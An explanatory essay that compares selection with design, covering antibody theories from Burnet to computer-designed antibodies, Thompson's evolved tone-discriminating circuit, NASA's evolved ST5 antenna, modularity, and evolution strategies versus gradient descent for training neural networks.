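Tolerance of the body's own tissue was also not decisive evidence for selection. *A Brief Chronicle of Antibody Research and Technological Advances* credits a 1953 paper by Peter Medawar's group with the evidence that mice can acquire tolerance. The group injected unborn mice with cells from another strain, and the mice later accepted skin grafts from that strain. On Burnet's theory, any cell that matched the foreign tissue had been lost because it met that tissue too early. In *Genes and Antibodies*, however, Lederberg (1959)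 considered instructive theories equally able to use this rule, since an immature cell could respond to an antigen by shutting down, regardless of where its antibodies got their shape.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg set out nine propositions to show which parts of the dispute mattered. He regarded only the fifth as central to selection, that each cell makes a little of its own antibody before any antigen reaches it. The first four described where the variety of antibodies might come from, and he thought a selective theory could be correct without them. The last four described how cells mature, multiply and persist, and could fit either kind of theory. Finding antibodies in the blood of an untreated animal did not prove the central proposition, because the animal might have met a similar antigen before.

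### Two antigens and one cell

Nossal joined Burnet's laboratory straight from medical school and privately thought clonal selection a bit crazy. He suggested trying to disprove it by giving an animal two antigens at once and looking for a single cell that made antibodies against both. Lederberg, who was about to visit the laboratory, knew how to handle single cells under a microscope.

In *Antibody Production by Single Cells*, Nossal and Lederberg (1958) injected rats with killed bacteria of two *Salmonella* types. These bacteria swim with whip-like flagella, and antibodies against the flagella stop them. Nossal and Lederberg teased the rats' lymph nodes apart and put single cells into tiny droplets in mineral oil. After four hours they added five to ten live bacteria of one type to each droplet, then some of the other type, and watched which ones stopped swimming. Each cell that acted against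 the bacteria acted against only one of the two types.

Nossal continued the work for four years, two of them with Olavi Mäkelä. Of 3,628 active cells, only two made antibody that reacted with both types. He suspected that these cells had two nuclei, or that their antibodies bound something both types shared.

How surprising this low count is depends on how common active cells were. If each antigen independently caused a share p of all cells to make antibody, the proportion of active cells making both kinds would be p/(2 − p). About 190 of the 3,628 cells should then have made both if p were 10%, and about 18 if it were 1%. Chance alone would explain a count as low as two only if p were around 0.1%.

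A defender of templates could still reply that a cell which takes up one antigen becomes closed to others. Melvin Cohn and Edwin Lennox had also found contrary evidence in rabbits immunised against two bacterial viruses, where some cells made two antibodies. Lederberg suggested that the timing might matter. If a cell can carry two antibodies chosen at random, hardly any cell will have the two that an experimenter tests for. But if the animal receives one antigen first, the cells that match it multiply, and the second antigen can then select the few that match both.

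Nossal's later work with Gordon Ada tested the template theory more directly. They gave rats a highly radioactive antigen and used photographic film to look for it in 216 single antibody-making cells. One silver grain above the background would have meant four molecules of antigen. The cells averaged 0.4 grains below the background. Pauling's mechanism needs an antigen molecule beside every antibody as it folds, but these cells apparently had none.

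Nossal thought the formal proof came only in 1976, when he and Beverley Pike took cells from animals that had never received the antigen and separated out those that bound it. They then grew single cells into clones and showed that the clones' antibodies had the same specificity as the original cells' receptors. By then, he recalls, the result drew little comment.

### Unfolding an antibody

Chemists could also test Pauling's assumption that all antibodies have the same chain of amino acids. If he was right, an antibody that unfolded completely would lose the shape it had taken from the antigen, and could not bind again without another antigen to fold against. If the order of the amino acids determines the fold, the antibody should refold and bind again without that help.

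Earlier tests had not ruled out moulding by the antigen. Fred Karush had found that antibodies survive repeated treatment with urea, which unfolds proteins, and he credited their disulfide bonds, which are strong links between sulphur atoms in different parts of the chain. The antigen might have determined which of these bonds formed, and the bonds might then have guided the chain back into shape. A proper test therefore had to break the bonds as well as unfold the chain.

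Edgar Haber reported doing this in *Recovery of Antigenic Specificity after Denaturation and Complete Reduction of Disulfides* (Haber, 1964). He took rabbit antibodies against the enzyme ribonuclease and cut off a fragment that binds it. He unfolded the fragment completely and broke all its disulfide bonds, then let it refold and form new bonds with no ribonuclease present. Whitney and Tanford (1965), in *Recovery of Specific Activity after Complete Unfolding and Reduction of an Antibody*, quote his figures for two experiments, in which the protein that stayed in solution regained 27% and 20% of the original binding activity.

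That is a modest recovery, but far more than chance would give. The fragment's six disulfide bonds join twelve sulphur atoms in pairs, and there are 11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 10,395 ways to pair them. Even if the fragment's two chains form their own bonds before they join, only one molecule in 1,575 would be expected to pair them correctly by chance.

Haber had not checked whether an ordinary globulin fragment, put through the same treatment, would also stick to ribonuclease. Whitney and Tanford ran this control in a similar experiment with antibodies against dinitrophenyl, a small synthetic group. Their antibody fragments regained 14% to 24% of their activity, while fragments of ordinary globulin bound none of the chemical. To rule out leftover antigen acting as a mould, they washed one sample until any trace would have been diluted 800,000-fold. After allowing for damage from the washing, the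 recovery was about the same.

They also tested the template theory by letting ordinary globulin fragments refold in a hundredfold excess of the chemical. The procedure was close to what Pauling and Campbell had claimed to do with whole globulin, but the fragments gained no detectable binding. The chemical did help the true antibody fragments recover stronger binding, probably because it favoured good pairings between the two kinds of chain.

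Haber's result ruled out the idea that the antigen moulds an antibody by directing how it folds, but it did not rule out every form of instruction. Whitney and Tanford noted that his result also fitted a proposal by Richard Schweet and Ray Owen, in which the antigen changes how a cell reads its gene, producing a new order of amino acids. The cells without antigen and the 1976 clones count against that proposal, because in both cases the right antibody appeared without the antigen's help. Together, these experiments leave selection as almost the only role for the antigen.

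### Selection inside an animal

Biologists later found the source of the variety that Burnet had assumed. A developing B cell, the kind of lymphocyte that makes antibodies, builds its antibody genes by joining segments of DNA. An antibody has two kinds of chain, heavy and light. The heavy chain's gene uses one segment from each of three types, and humans have roughly 40, 23 and 6 working segments of these types, which gives about 5,520 combinations. The light chain has about 320, so there are about 1.8 million possible pairs. Enzymes also remove and add DNA letters at random where the segments meet, which multiplies the number enormously.

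Ellerman's figure of at least 10¹⁵ antibodies must be the number this process could make. An adult has about 10¹¹ B cells, most of which make only one kind of antibody, so an adult can have no more than about one in 10,000 of the possible antibodies at a time. That is enough that an animal usually has a cell that binds a new antigen weakly, but it seldom has one that binds it as well as possible.

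Most new B cells that bind strongly to the body's own tissue die, become unresponsive or replace part of their antibody. The others circulate. When an antigen binds one of them and other immune cells send a confirming signal, the cell divides many times. Some of its descendants release antibody within about a week.

Others move into germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen, where they go through a second, finer round of selection. Their antibody genes mutate at about one letter in a thousand per division, roughly a million times the normal rate. The cells then compete for antigen and for help from T cells, another kind of lymphocyte. Those that capture more antigen get more help and survive to divide and mutate again. Immunologists call the resulting improvement in binding affinity maturation.

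The parts of the genes that matter for binding have about 700 letters, so a cell acquires a little under one mutation per division. A particular change to a particular letter appears about once in 3,000 divisions, and two particular changes appear in the same division about once in nine million. A germinal centre has only a few thousand cells, so the pair would take a very long time to appear together. But if the first change helps by itself, selection can spread it before the second appears.

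Mutation at this rate also destroys good antibodies. Lederberg had imagined a slower rate, at which one division in ten produces a mutant. After ten generations, about 600 of 1,000 cells would still have the original antibody, and he observed that selection would have to compensate for the rest. In a germinal centre, selection has to compensate for much more, and a large share of the cells die.

Binding strength is usually given as a dissociation constant, the concentration of free antigen at which half of the antibody's binding sites are full, so a lower constant means tighter binding. Over several weeks, affinity maturation often lowers the constant about a thousandfold, from around one micromolar to around one nanomolar. With free antigen at 10 nanomolar, the original antibody would have about 1% of its sites full and the matured one about 91%.

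None of this would happen if antigens moulded antibodies. The hundredth antibody from a mould should be no better than the first, and a booster injection would mainly replace lost moulds. The choice between the two theories affects medical practice here, because doctors leave weeks or months between some vaccine doses partly to give the cells time to mutate and compete.

### Antibodies from a computer

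Chemists used the immune system's method long before they could design an antibody. In directed evolution, a researcher makes many mutants of a protein, tests them for a useful property and mutates the best again. In the early 1990s, Frances Arnold used it on an enzyme that works poorly in an industrial solvent, and after a few rounds she had a version 256 times as active in that solvent. Others put antibodies on the surface of viruses that infect bacteria and selected those that bound to a target. People set the goal in these projects, as they do for a genetic algorithm, but they found the molecules by selection.

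Computer design starts from the target. *Technological advancements in antibody-based therapeutics for treatment of diseases*, a review, defines *de novo* design as generating an antibody's sequence and structure without using an existing antibody as a template. Many programs for this are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from protein structures and can then turn a random arrangement into a plausible protein in many small steps.

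The programs differ in how much information they need beforehand. DiffAb needs the structure of an antibody already attached to the antigen, and it replaces the loops that touch the antigen with new ones. It is therefore of little use for a target that no known antibody binds. The version of RFdiffusion described in *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion*, by Bennett, Watson and colleagues (2025), can build loops for a patch of the target that the user chooses.

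As in Pauling's theory, the shape of the antigen now determines the shape of the antibody. But in his theory the order of the amino acids was fixed and the antigen guided the folding. The programs choose an order that should make the chain fold into the required shape without the antigen. Pauling could find no reasonable mechanism by which the antigen would determine the order.

An antibody can match its design very closely. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Biotech Drug Discovery and Product Development* reports that the backbones of antibodies designed with RFdiffusion differed from the computer model by as little as 0.9 ångströms, less than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. The targets included a surface protein of the influenza virus and a toxin from the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*.

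Designing the antibodies still required a good deal of selection. For some targets, Bennett and colleagues had to test thousands of designs using yeast display, in which each yeast cell carries one design on its surface and a machine separates the cells that bind the target, much as an antigen selects B cells. The first successful designs bound only moderately well. The researchers improved them with OrthoRep, in which yeast copies a chosen gene with many errors but copies its other genes normally. After further sorting, the binding reached the nanomolar range that affinity maturation reaches in an animal.

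Companies claim much better odds. Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound their targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and design and laboratory testing together took less than two weeks. These are the company's own figures. If every design had the same 16% chance, 20 designs would include at least one success for about 97% of targets, but the company found one for only half. Success must therefore vary greatly between targets, as the number of resistant bacteria did between Luria and Delbrück's cultures. A customer with a difficult target should expect a success rate well below the average.

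The two weeks also leave out the time it took to make the design possible. Researchers trained RFdiffusion on the Protein Data Bank, an archive largely of proteins from living things, and its antibody designs keep the framework of a known antibody while the program generates new loops. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Antibody Design* describes another model, AbX, that uses evolutionary information explicitly. The programs therefore benefit from hundreds of millions of years of selection, as does a mouse, which inherits its antibody gene segments and the enzymes that shuffle them. A fair comparison of speed should count this history for both the programs and the mouse, or for neither.

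### Who needs to know where an antibody came from

If an immune system and a design program arrive at the same antibody, and a factory makes both in the same way, a patient has no reason to prefer one, because the vials would contain the same thing. The argument that origin makes no practical difference seems correct to me for finished molecules with the same structure.

Manufacturers mostly choose between molecules that have passed the same early tests, and a molecule's origin helps them decide what to test next. A human antibody comes from a cell that successfully folded and released it, in a body that removes many antibodies against its own tissue. A new design has no such history, so a careful manufacturer would check early for poor folding and for binding to human proteins. But the body selects antibodies at the concentrations found in blood. A drug may have to stay dissolved in a syringe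 for two years at ten to twenty times that concentration, and a natural antibody can fail to do so as easily as a designed one.

Skipping the body's own selection can be dangerous. In a cancer trial reported in 2013, doctors treated two patients with T cells carrying a receptor that researchers had altered to bind a tumour protein more strongly. The receptor also bound titin, a protein in heart muscle, and both patients died. Laboratory tests had not revealed the danger. The altered receptor had never gone through the selection that normally removes many T cells that bind strongly to the body's own proteins.

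Regulators ask for evidence about the product and the factory. Knowing how an antibody was discovered can help them decide which dangers need more evidence, but a label for its origin is less useful. The World Health Organization used to require the names of antibody drugs to include a syllable for the source of the sequence, such as "o" for mouse and "u" for human, but dropped it for new drugs in 2017. A human sequence does not guarantee that the patient's body will accept the drug. Many patients make antibodies against adalimumab, an arthritis drug with a fully human sequence.

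The route to an antibody matters most to a patient when the antigen changes. The COVID-19 drug bamlanivimab came from the blood of a recovered patient, but the US Food and Drug Administration restricted its use in January 2022 because it did not work against the Omicron variant. A designed antibody would also have failed if Omicron had altered the patch it bound. People who had recovered from COVID-19 or been vaccinated still had many kinds of B cells, some of which could bind the new variant, multiply and mutate again.

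## An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna beside designed ones

Engineers can give the same specification to a human designer and to an evolutionary search and measure both results. Such clean comparisons are rare in biology. One well-documented search produced a circuit that distinguishes two tones, and another produced an antenna for NASA satellites. Both devices did very well on their tests, but changes in conditions or requirements affected them differently.

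### Thompson's tone circuit

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved his circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many identical cells. Settings in the chip's memory determine what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours, so a computer can quickly load a new circuit. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson used only a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Their settings took up 1,800 bits, allowing 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible circuits.

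The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and a steady 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock that ticks a million times a second, because a designer could make the circuit count the ticks in each cycle, 1,000 for the low tone and 100 for the high one. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than five nanoseconds, and even a cycle of the high tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

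Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The program produced the other 49 from parents it picked by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations per new string.

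The search's success depended on the scoring rule. Earlier attempts scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1, and they failed. Scoring the average voltage gives credit for slight improvements, much as the clicking lock rewards one correct cut. Thompson also had to adjust the score to give nothing to circuits that copied the input to the output, because the search would otherwise have got stuck on them.

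None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best one still mostly copied its input. The circuits had clearly improved by generation 650, and the last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. Testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each would take about 14.5 days, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Thompson worked on another project while the search ran, so it took none of his working hours.

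To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held cells at constant values and left them that way if the circuit performed as well as before. The circuit used only 32 cells. Surprisingly, holding certain other cells constant made it perform worse, although no path of wires led from them to the output. The effect was usually small, such as an occasional unwanted pulse, but in one case it was severe, even though the cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

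Thompson and a colleague later probed the running circuit and found that it responded to how long the input stayed high in each cycle, yet they could detect no activity in the chip during that time. The output was correct within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, so something in the chip must have kept track of the time. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips worked. The unconnected cells lay on or beside the route of signals whose delays were critical, and probably adjusted those delays slightly.

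Designers of digital circuits avoid relying on such effects. Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware* that a logic gate is a powerful amplifier that behaves like a logic gate only once its voltages have settled. Designers make the circuit wait for this, usually with a clock. The manufacturer then guarantees that the same design will work on every chip of that type within a stated range of conditions.

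### Heat, cold and other chips

During the experiment, the chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C. At that temperature, the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, so it handled many tones that had not been used in its evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the high tone sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts. He also cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, and the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

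The evolved circuit's performance declined gradually, whereas a digital circuit usually works normally until it is close to its limits and then fails abruptly. The evolved circuit would therefore give its user more warning, but over a much narrower range of temperatures.

Thompson also moved the circuits to a different part of the same chip, where the best one's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours at five seconds per test, restored perfect performance. The best circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same type. A designed circuit with a clock would have needed no adjustment in either case.

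These results illustrate the weakest sense of "same performance". The evolved circuit and a designed one that counts clock ticks would both get perfect scores on a test with the two tones, on the original chip at the original temperature. Someone who knew how each circuit was made would still have good reason to try the evolved one on a second chip before ordering it in bulk.

The weakness came from testing under a narrow range of conditions, though, which evolution does not require. *Re: Keeping AI at bay* (Leitl, 2001), a mailing-list post, answers a question about whether a circuit evolved under normal working conditions would look more normal. Leitl thought the experiment should have varied the temperature and picked a chip at random for each test. Thompson had already proposed something similar in 1996, with about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

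According to Gordon and Bentley, he then tried this by evolving the final population from the first experiment further on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions in which the circuit was supposed to work. Circuits with some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

In a later experiment with Paul Layzell, he tested every circuit on four chips at once. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design* (Silva and Floriano, 2009), a student presentation on this experiment, explains that a circuit's score was its worst result on any of the chips. A circuit that scored 0.7 on all four would therefore beat one that scored 1, 1, 1 and 0, even though the latter has the better average. Cells could use a clock this time but did not have to. Silva and Floriano report that the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature, although nobody could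 say exactly why it worked.

Evolution can also produce circuits for conditions in which standard ones fail. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate that NASA researchers evolved to work at 27 °C. An AND gate should switch on only when both of its inputs are on, but this one increasingly gave false responses as the temperature rose to 180 °C, so the researchers evolved another for 180 °C. In simulations, a conventional AND gate fails at 320 °C, while a gate evolved for that temperature works.

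### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, or ST5, launched three satellites in March 2006 to study the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite was about half a metre across and carried one antenna on top and one underneath. A contractor hired by the mission's managers had designed a quadrifilar helix, an antenna with four wires wound in a spiral. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, some of them at NASA's Ames Research Center, evolved alternatives.

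Their main program evolved instructions for building an antenna, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. It followed the instructions in a simulator, then multiplied three scores together and looked for the lowest product. The first score measured how well the antenna matched the radio's electronics at the two frequencies it used. The second measured how far the antenna's gain, its signal strength in a given direction, fell short of the target. The third counted the directions in which the gain was below the required minimum. A second program described antennas by lists of numbers. According to Hornby, Lohn and Linden, the best antenna from each program outperformed the contractor's.

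| | Contractor's helix | Evolved antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency with two of the same kind | 38% | 93% |
| Work to design and build | about five person-months | about three person-months |
| Extra circuit to coordinate the wires' signals | needed | not needed |

With one evolved antenna and one helix, the efficiency was 80%. If efficiency has its usual meaning, the share of the supplied power that an antenna radiates, two helices need about 2.4 times as much power as two evolved antennas to radiate the same amount. SpaceNews reports that the computers took only about ten hours to produce the initial design, so most of the three person-months must have gone into other work, such as setting up the search and building the antenna.

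The team that evolved the antennas also published the comparison, and chose its best antenna from many runs. A different contractor might have designed a better helix. Still, the evolved antenna met a demanding specification, and the team tested it on a model of the satellite as well as in a simulator.

While the first evolved antenna was being tested for flight, NASA changed the mission to a much lower orbit. The antennas now also had to provide some gain in directions close to straight up. The first antenna had four identical arms, and this symmetry left it with no signal straight up, so evolving more antennas of the same kind would not have helped.

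The team therefore switched to antennas with a single arm and ruled out branches, which were difficult to make precisely. It also changed the score to favour an even signal all round, because the satellites would be spinning. Within a month it had designed and built a new antenna, which flew on the mission. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* calls the changes to the programs minimal, but they depended on engineers who understood why the old shape could not work. The contractor might also have revised the helix quickly, so the month alone does not prove that evolution is faster at meeting a changed requirement.

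The antenna was evolved in a simulator, so its design could not depend on effects the simulator left out, as Thompson's circuit did. But a simulator can also allow designs that cannot be built. According to Gordon and Bentley, John Koza and colleagues evolved many circuits that they could not build because their simulator allowed extremely high currents.

A more recent approach is to evolve a circuit in the notation that designers use. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests select among them. It removed unnecessary bits from the description of an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already highly optimised. Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming chip. DeepMind acknowledged that its standard design software had independently found the same saving at a later stage,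 so for this circuit AlphaEvolve made the saving earlier but did not produce a better chip. Unlike Thompson's circuit, the new version was easy to check, because engineers could read both the original and the change.

### Changes and repairs

Suppose a customer wants to separate tones of 3 kHz and 5 kHz instead. A designer can adapt the circuit that counts clock ticks just by changing the count at which the output switches. Nobody knows which of the 1,800 bits to change in Thompson's circuit, so the search would have to run again. It could start from the existing population and would need little human work, but it would occupy the equipment for hours or days.

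Unlike the designed circuit, the designed antenna had no single number to change, and neither did the evolved one. Evolution is most competitive when a human designer would also have to start nearly from scratch, and when a simulator or a quick physical test can score the results.

Repairs are also harder if nobody knows what each part does. In one corner of Thompson's circuit, holding a single cell constant often had too small an effect for his tests to detect, but holding all the cells there constant had a noticeable one. A technician who replaced suspect parts one at a time could easily miss a fault spread across several such cells.

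On the other hand, an evolved circuit may need fewer repairs. Evolutionary searches tend to settle on solutions whose close variants also work well, because most of the offspring of such solutions survive. An evolved circuit should therefore often tolerate a fault that has the same effect as a mutation. Gordon and Bentley describe how Thompson tested this idea on an evolved robot controller, in which a memory bit stuck at one value had much the same effect as a mutation. The controller tolerated such faults quite well, but Thompson could not show that evolution was the reason, because he had no other easy way to make equally good controllers for comparison.

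Layzell also found that when a fault disabled the best circuit, another member of the population often still worked. These circuits descended from an earlier best design that worked differently. Keeping the whole population therefore provides varied spares.

Manufacturers usually make millions of identical copies of a design. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, point out that a few operating systems and chip designs run almost all the world's computers, so one method of attack can work on a great many machines. People, by contrast, vary in the genes that determine which fragments of a germ their immune systems can recognise, which makes it hard for any germ to escape detection in everyone. But designers can add variety too. Most operating systems now place programs at random locations in memory, so that an attacker cannot rely on knowing where they are.

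### Modular or tangled?

People often assume that designed things are modular, with separate parts for separate functions, and that evolved things are tangled. Thompson's circuit fits this view, with its many feedback loops and no obvious division into parts. He was not surprised, since nothing in his method favoured modules. He argued that human designers need modules because, without them, someone designing his circuit on paper would have to consider the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Designers avoid this by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately and limiting how the parts affect one another. An evolutionary search doesn't need this division because it only has to measure what the whole circuit does.

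Yet organisms contain many modules. In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on a single gene in the wings, legs and antennae of fruit flies, and eyes grew there. The corresponding mouse gene also produced fly eyes. The steps for building an eye therefore form a unit that one gene can start almost anywhere in the fly's body.

In 1962, Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect modules in evolved things. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches with 1,000 parts, where any unfinished assembly falls apart when it is put down. Each time they add a part, there is a 1% chance of an interruption. A watchmaker who assembles all 1,000 parts in one go succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts. One who first makes stable units of ten parts completes each unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The comparison is rough because organisms don't come together from loose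 parts, but it shows how stable units can help a process without foresight.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed in 2005 that the goal of selection also affects whether modules evolve. They evolved simple logic circuits in a computer. With a fixed goal, the circuits generally turned out tangled. When the goal switched every 20 generations between two tasks that shared the same subtasks, the circuits evolved a module for each subtask and adapted to each switch within a few generations. This may help explain why so many organisms are modular, if they have faced similarly related challenges over time.

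Organisms also have features that nobody would plan. The nerve to a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the whole neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up. This route was short in the giraffe's fish ancestors, which had no neck. As necks evolved and grew longer, the nerve gradually lengthened but kept the same path.

Designed systems can accumulate similar problems. According to Schrom and colleagues, engineers build up computer security piece by piece as new threats appear. Engineers could in principle replace a whole system at once, but past decisions often limit what they do. For example, when Netscape released the code of the Mozilla web browser in 1998, a change to one file could affect an average of about 17% of all the files, directly or through other files. A redesign later that year cut this to under 3%. Both versions were designed, but the original's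 designers had evidently given less priority to keeping the parts separate.

The general rule is therefore unreliable, though it has some basis. Designers have a strong reason to use modules, because they need to understand their own work, while evolution produces modules only under some conditions. It is harder to say how often evolution does so, because the best-known examples may not be typical. In 2019, AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* proposed comparing the two across more than thirty problems, from flying to storing energy, but reported no results.

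### Judging origin by inspection

An expert could probably guess that a computer had found the shape of the ST5 antenna, since Linden and colleagues thought an expert designer would be unlikely to produce one like it. In *On the Origin of Samples*, Yampolskiy (2016) asks whether anyone could reliably tell evolved organisms from engineered ones. He proposes giving scientists 50 organisms that evolved naturally and 50 that people engineered, without records of their origin, and asking them to sort the organisms into the two groups.

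He expects this to be difficult because most of the usual evidence fits both explanations. Useless remnants may be left over from evolution, like the wings of flightless birds, or from earlier versions of a design, like ashtrays in aeroplanes. Similar DNA can indicate common descent, but similarity can also come from reuse, as when programmers carry code from one version of Windows to the next. Poor design also fits both explanations, since engineers make mistakes too.

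Such examples show only that both explanations are possible. A feature can still be useful evidence if it is more common in one group. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of evolved circuits and 1% of designed ones contain unconnected cells that affect the output. In a collection with equal numbers of each, a circuit with such cells has about a 95% chance of being evolved.

Some features are close to conclusive evidence of design. Geneticists have inserted readable text into DNA, including whole books, and a long message of this kind could not plausibly arise by chance. Yampolskiy also considers parts that natural selection could not produce because every route to them passes through forms that survive less well. We don't know whether living things could contain such parts, because DNA can vary in so many ways that another route may nearly always exist.

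Yampolskiy argues that the general problem of telling evolved systems from designed ones has no solution if neither process has limited computing resources and both are equally likely beforehand. Real cases do have limits, so a complex organism that appeared within a year, for example, cannot be the product of natural evolution alone. But an engineer who wants to hide her work can leave out any message and imitate natural forms, so a lack of obvious signs of design proves little.

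The answer also depends on what counts as engineered. Yampolskiy includes anything an intentional agent contributed to, so Thompson's circuit and the ST5 antenna would both count, although no person worked out either layout. An inspector who recognized both as products of an evolutionary search, and so labeled them evolved rather than engineered, would get both wrong on Yampolskiy's test.

If an evolved circuit and a designed one have identical settings, inspection cannot show which is which. Only records, such as the earlier generations of a search or a designer's drafts, could show how each came about.

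## Neural networks trained by selection and by gradient: time and reach

Engineers can train the same neural network by selection or by gradient descent, which allows a cleaner comparison than circuits and antennas do. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training changes them. An evolution strategy tries random changes, while gradient descent calculates which changes would help. Both can start from the same weights and optimize the same score.

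Selection and gradient training may still differ in time (how much work they need to reach a given score) and in reach (which problems they can solve at all).

### Two ways to change the weights

Evolution strategies began as plain selection. In Ingo Rechenberg's 1965 version, one parent produced one altered offspring, and the better of the two became the next parent. Modern versions are more complex. The one that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied to language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* repeats four steps.

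1. Draw N random lists of numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, each with one number for every weight.
2. Add a small multiple of each list to the current weights θ, which gives N slightly different networks.
3. Run each network on the task, and convert its score to a z-score Z, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average.
4. Move the weights by the average of the lists, each multiplied by its z-score:

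θ_new = θ + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where α sets the size of the step.

Suppose three variants score 7, 5 and 3. Their z-scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the program adds some of the first change, ignores the second and subtracts some of the third. It then discards all three variants, so it only loosely fits the definition of a selectionist system, which keeps the variants that do well.

Gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of producing variants. The program runs the network on some examples and measures the error in its outputs. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate how much a slight increase in each weight would change the error. These values form the gradient, and the program moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to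 Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that leaving out the backward pass saves about two-thirds of the computation. Calculating a full gradient therefore takes about as much computation as running the network three times, however many weights it has.

Gradient training is closer to Ellerman's generative mechanism than to selection or instruction, since outside information settles the form step by step. But Ellerman's switches stay where the first message puts them, while a weight may move up and down thousands of times. Gradient training isn't selection, because there are no alternatives to select from. It isn't quite instruction either, because the training examples show which outputs are right but contain no weights to copy. The correction also depends on the network's current weights, so two networks with different random starting weights get different corrections from the same example. They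 usually end up with different weights even if they score equally well.

Most of the recent evidence compares evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, which combines trials with gradients. For example, a language model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and a gradient step makes the better answers more likely. Reinforcement learning here tries different answers, whereas an evolution strategy tries different weights.

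### Why random steps slow down

In a large network, almost every random change is nearly useless. The n weights can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, where the gradient gives the direction in which a small step helps most. If each of a random step's n components is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the step's length is close to √n, by Pythagoras' theorem. Its component along the best direction is a single normally distributed number, u, which usually lies between −2 and 2 however large n is. The step's alignment with the best direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore about u/√n.

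If a program tries this step and its exact opposite, one of the two goes the right way and has an alignment of |u|/√n. The average of |u| is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so

average alignment of the better step ≈ 0.8/√n.

In a network with a hundred weights, a small step in the better direction gains 0.08 times as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and in a network with a million weights it gains 0.0008 times as much.

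Longer steps do not solve the problem, because they overshoot. Suppose the error is shaped like a round bowl in n dimensions, with the best weights at the bottom. Even if every step had the ideal length, each pair of steps tried would shrink the squared distance to the bottom by only about one part in n. Halving the distance would take about 1.4n pairs, or 1.4 million for a million weights. Following the gradient downhill leads straight to the bottom from anywhere in the bowl.

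Trying more variants helps little if the program keeps only the best one. The best of a thousand random steps has an average alignment with the gradient of about 3.2/√n, where n is the number of weights, and the best of a million has about 4.9/√n. Averaging all the steps, weighted by score, works better with the same trials because the parts along the gradient add up and the rest largely cancels. With N variants, the alignment is then about √(N/n), as long as N is much smaller than n. For a million weights and a thousand variants, keeping the best gives an alignment of 0.003 and averaging gives 0.03. Even with averaging, roughly matching the gradient would take about a million variants per step.

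### Information per generation

Natural selection has a similar difficulty, since an organism's survival reveals very little about which of its genes were responsible. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay estimated how much information a population can store in its genes per generation. In his model, a genome has G positions, each right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives.

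Without sex, such a population gains about one bit per generation. Each genome survives or dies as a whole, and new differences between genomes come only from mutation, which does more harm than good once the genome is fairly fit. With sex, the population can gain about √G bits per generation, where G is the number of positions in the genome. For a genome of 100 million positions, that is about 10,000 times as fast.

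The square root comes from the random shuffling of genes. If each of a genome's G positions independently has an even chance of being right, the number of right positions has a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000 in this example. The fitter half of a normally distributed population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 4,000 right positions to the average genome. Selection reduces the variation, but sexual recombination restores much of it for the next round.

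MacKay's model makes selection look more effective than it is in nature, because it assumes that every position contributes separately to fitness and that luck plays no part in survival. In nature, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring dies out about 98% of the time, mostly in the first few generations, when only a few organisms carry it.

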